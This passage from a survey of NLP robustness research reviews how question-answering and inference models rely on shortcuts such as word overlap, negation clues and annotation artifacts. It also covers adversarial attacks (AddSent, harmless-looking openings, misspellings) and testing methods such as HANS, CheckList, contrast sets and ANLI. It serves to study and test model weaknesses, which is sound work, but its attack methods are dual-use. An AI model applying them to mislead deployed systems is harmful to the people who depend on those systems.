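where F is the probability of the model's answer and α runs from 0 (the empty question) to 1 (the full one). Adding up gradients along this path helps when a model is already confident. In the toy film-review classifier, small changes to "perfect" barely affect the probability of 0.92. But that probability is 0.42 higher than for an empty input at (0, 0), and integrated gradients credit the whole difference to the word.

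A model that answered questions about pictures relied mostly on general words such as "how" and "what". Asked how symmetrical some white bricks were, it correctly answered "very". It gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were. Replacing the subject of a question with an unrelated noun, such as "copyrights", left 75.6% of the model's correct answers unchanged.

The model also kept more than half of its accuracy when "color" was the only word left in any question. Most of those correct answers came from the picture and from guessing common answers, since the model kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no question at all.

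The same model was too sensitive to words that should not matter. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote three harmless openings, such as "in not a lot of words", from words that received high credit. The model answered 61.1% of the original questions correctly, but only 19% correctly with each of the three openings. With three openings made from words that received little credit, such as "tell me", the figure was 46.9%.

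A system that answered questions about tables did even worse, falling from 33.5% accuracy to 3.3% when an answer had to stay correct with each of four such phrases. Some of its correct answers were also lucky. For example, it found the nation with the most gold medals by taking the first row, which worked because the table was sorted by rank. On rearranged tables, its accuracy was 23%.

The measure also helps explain when AddSent works. Jia and Liang had found that models were more likely to answer correctly despite its misleading sentences when the question closely matched the original passage. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 attacks on a newer model and found that they failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that the model relied on, and 40% of the time otherwise.

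### Labels that half a sentence pair gives away

A model can ignore words and still answer correctly if the remaining ones predict the answer. The analysis of trigger phrases had linked words such as "nobody" to particular labels in SNLI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how well such clues predict the label by training a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two MNLI test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against a baseline of about 35%.

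The clues came from the way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. They often made the true sentence by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", the possibly true sentence by adding a reason or purpose, and the false sentence by using a negation. Length was also a clue, because the possibly true sentences tended to be longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example of a true sentence for dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors."

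Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which the simple classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones, and 87.6% and 64.1% on one of the MNLI test sets. Ordinary test scores therefore overstated how well the models reasoned. But the simple classifier got every hard pair wrong, so a model that got 72.7% of them right must have used more than the classifier's clues, presumably including the premise.

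Deleting the easy pairs from the training data would not solve the problem. If a developer removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would become a clue that a pair is not a contradiction.

### Changing one word in a premise

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) used hypotheses that reveal much less on their own. The researchers made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in a premise from SNLI's training data. If a man is holding a saxophone in the premise and an electric guitar in the hypothesis, the correct label is "contradiction", because SNLI treats both sentences as describing the same event. Crowd workers checked the labels, and the researchers estimated human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test set.

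| Model | SNLI test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM, which also uses WordNet | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| WordNet rules alone | not given | 85.8% |

KIM, a version of ESIM with added information about how words are related, lost far less accuracy than ESIM. ESIM could learn such relations, but only from many examples. ESIM was right 40.2% of the time when a pair of swapped words had never appeared in a training contradiction, 70.6% with one to four such examples, and 98.5% with at least 100.

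The models did well on synonyms. Decomposable Attention classified 97.5% of the synonym examples correctly, but only 15.2% of the contradictions between countries, such as Mexico and Peru. Glockner and colleagues suspect that the models were relying on the overlap between the sentences rather than recognizing synonyms. A model that always answers "entailment" when two sentences are almost identical would label the synonyms correctly but miss the contradictions between countries.

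### Word overlap as a substitute for grammar

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested this suspicion with a dataset called HANS. It contains 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates, in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. In half of the pairs, one of three rules of thumb gives the right label, and in the other half it gives the wrong one. The table shows the accuracy on HANS of a BERT model that was trained on MNLI and scored 84% there. Guessing would give 50% on HANS, which has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment".

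| Rule of thumb | Example that breaks it | BERT when the rule works | BERT when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence made from the premise's words follows from it | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of the premise's words follows from it | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause within the premise follows from it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

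Three older models mostly scored below 10% on pairs where the rules fail. The sentences are somewhat tricky for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded more than half of them for failing simple control questions, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers were equally accurate whether the rules held or failed, while BERT almost always answered "entailment".

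BERT misjudged every pair in which the subject and object had swapped places, although other research had found that it can tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore blame the training data more than the model's design. In MNLI, 2,158 pairs support the overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation only in the premise, so a model can learn another shortcut for them.

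After training on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples from the same templates, BERT scored 100% on all parts of HANS. Some of this improvement came from learning the templates. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of training, BERT did well on some of them but got others completely wrong. On a separate set of comparisons, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy on short sentences that break the overlap rule from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%.

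### Failures that begin with the embeddings

Misspelling attacks exploit a different weakness by making words unrecognizable to a word-level model. HotFlip found that a character-level model could give an altered word a vector close to that of another word. BERT breaks words into pieces, but single-character edits still hurt it more than they hurt a word-level LSTM in tests by Pruthi and colleagues.

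Glockner and colleagues' test used only words from the training data, so unknown words can't explain the failures on it. Similar embeddings can also cause errors on known words. Decomposable Attention, which kept its word embeddings fixed during training, was right on 46.2% of contradictions when the swapped words' embeddings had a similarity between 0.5 and 0.6, but on only 20.2% when the similarity was above 0.9.

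### Faults or useful patterns?

All of this assumes that a model is wrong to rely on such patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer another view, based on images. They define a feature as a function f that turns an input x into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst permitted change δ:

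E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] > 0,

where Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust, and an attacker can then reverse the ones that are not.

To test whether such features carry information, Ilyas and colleagues changed training images slightly so that a model misclassified them, then labelled each image with that wrong class. A picture might still look like a dog to a person but be labelled "cat". They trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, the new model scored 63.3% when the wrong classes were chosen at random. It still scored 43.7% when every class had its own fixed wrong label, so that relying on the visible content would give the wrong answer. Training on the original pictures gave 95.3%.

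The new model could have learned the correct classes only from the slight changes, though a little information may have leaked from visible features. This also helps explain why attacks transfer between models, because models trained on similar data learn similar features.

Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that all adversarial examples arise this way, and they cite researchers who constructed some without useful features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

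The argument fits the clues in SNLI well. A negation in the hypothesis predicts "contradiction" on SNLI's test set, so training for accuracy encourages a model to use it. The argument also fits the transfer of triggers between models. It fits input reduction less well, since the word "did" contains no information about how Tesla spent Astor's money.

Two differences limit the comparison with text. First, a cap on pixel changes defines Δ for images, but researchers disagree about which edits to a text are permissible. "Perfect" is a useful clue in film reviews, but its robustness depends on whether the attacker may replace it with "spotless". Second, the clues in SNLI come from how people wrote that one collection, and they can disappear when someone writes the sentences differently.

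For a direct test on text, researchers would relabel TextFooler's altered reviews with the attacked model's wrong answers, train a new model on them, and test it on ordinary reviews. They would also need to exclude reviews whose meaning had changed, because the "wrong" label may be right for those.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that any simple correlation between a feature and a label in a complex language task is spurious, because the rest of the text determines what a word contributes. A reader can't tell from the word "nobody" alone, for example, whether a hypothesis follows from its premise. On this view, a model that uses the word as a clue is doing well on the data set but not on the task. They also conclude that larger data sets won't solve the problem, because the writers' biases cause greater departures from the correlation-free ideal as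 a data set grows.

### Tests built around these failures

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted software testing to language models with a method called CheckList. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes its three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples of one skill, such as handling negation. An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the answer unchanged, and can detect oversensitivity. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should change the answer in a known way, and can detect overstability. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. A team that had already tested its commercial sentiment model extensively also found new bugs with CheckList.

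*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposes testing models on small groups of similar texts. Experts make slight edits to a test example, usually ones that change the correct answer, and label the results. The strictest score, contrast consistency, gives credit only if the model gets every text in a group right. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each text right would be consistent on only 66% of four-text groups (0.9⁴). A model that relies on one clue will often fail because the edits change the answer but leave the clue in place. Models scored up to 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests.

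*Adversarial NLI* (2019) had people write difficult examples against a running model. Writers saw a premise and a target label and tried to write a hypothesis that the model would misclassify, and other people checked the successful ones. The researchers then trained a stronger model and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. Training on the new examples produced the best results of the time on several older inference tests, but the new test set remained difficult.

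### Shortcuts that remain

New models can still learn the clues in SNLI. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a model that saw only the hypotheses linked "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" to contradiction, with an average confidence of 0.84. The paper's remedy gives less weight to training pairs with strong clues. Leaving out this remedy lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 points. Accuracy on SNLI can't measure how much the remedy reduced the model's reliance on clues, because the same clues also help on SNLI's test set.

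*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also predict labels from the hypotheses alone when language models had written them. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on another model's than on SNLI's, which suggests these models write in similar ways.

Neither paper tests whether today's leading chatbots use such clues, but there is better evidence that other weaknesses remain. In 2025, Amiraz and colleagues found that language models still answered from passages that only resembled the question, and Rajeev and colleagues misled reasoning models with irrelevant remarks. Zhao and colleagues, also in 2025, found that unusual misspellings did much more harm than common ones, at least to a small model.
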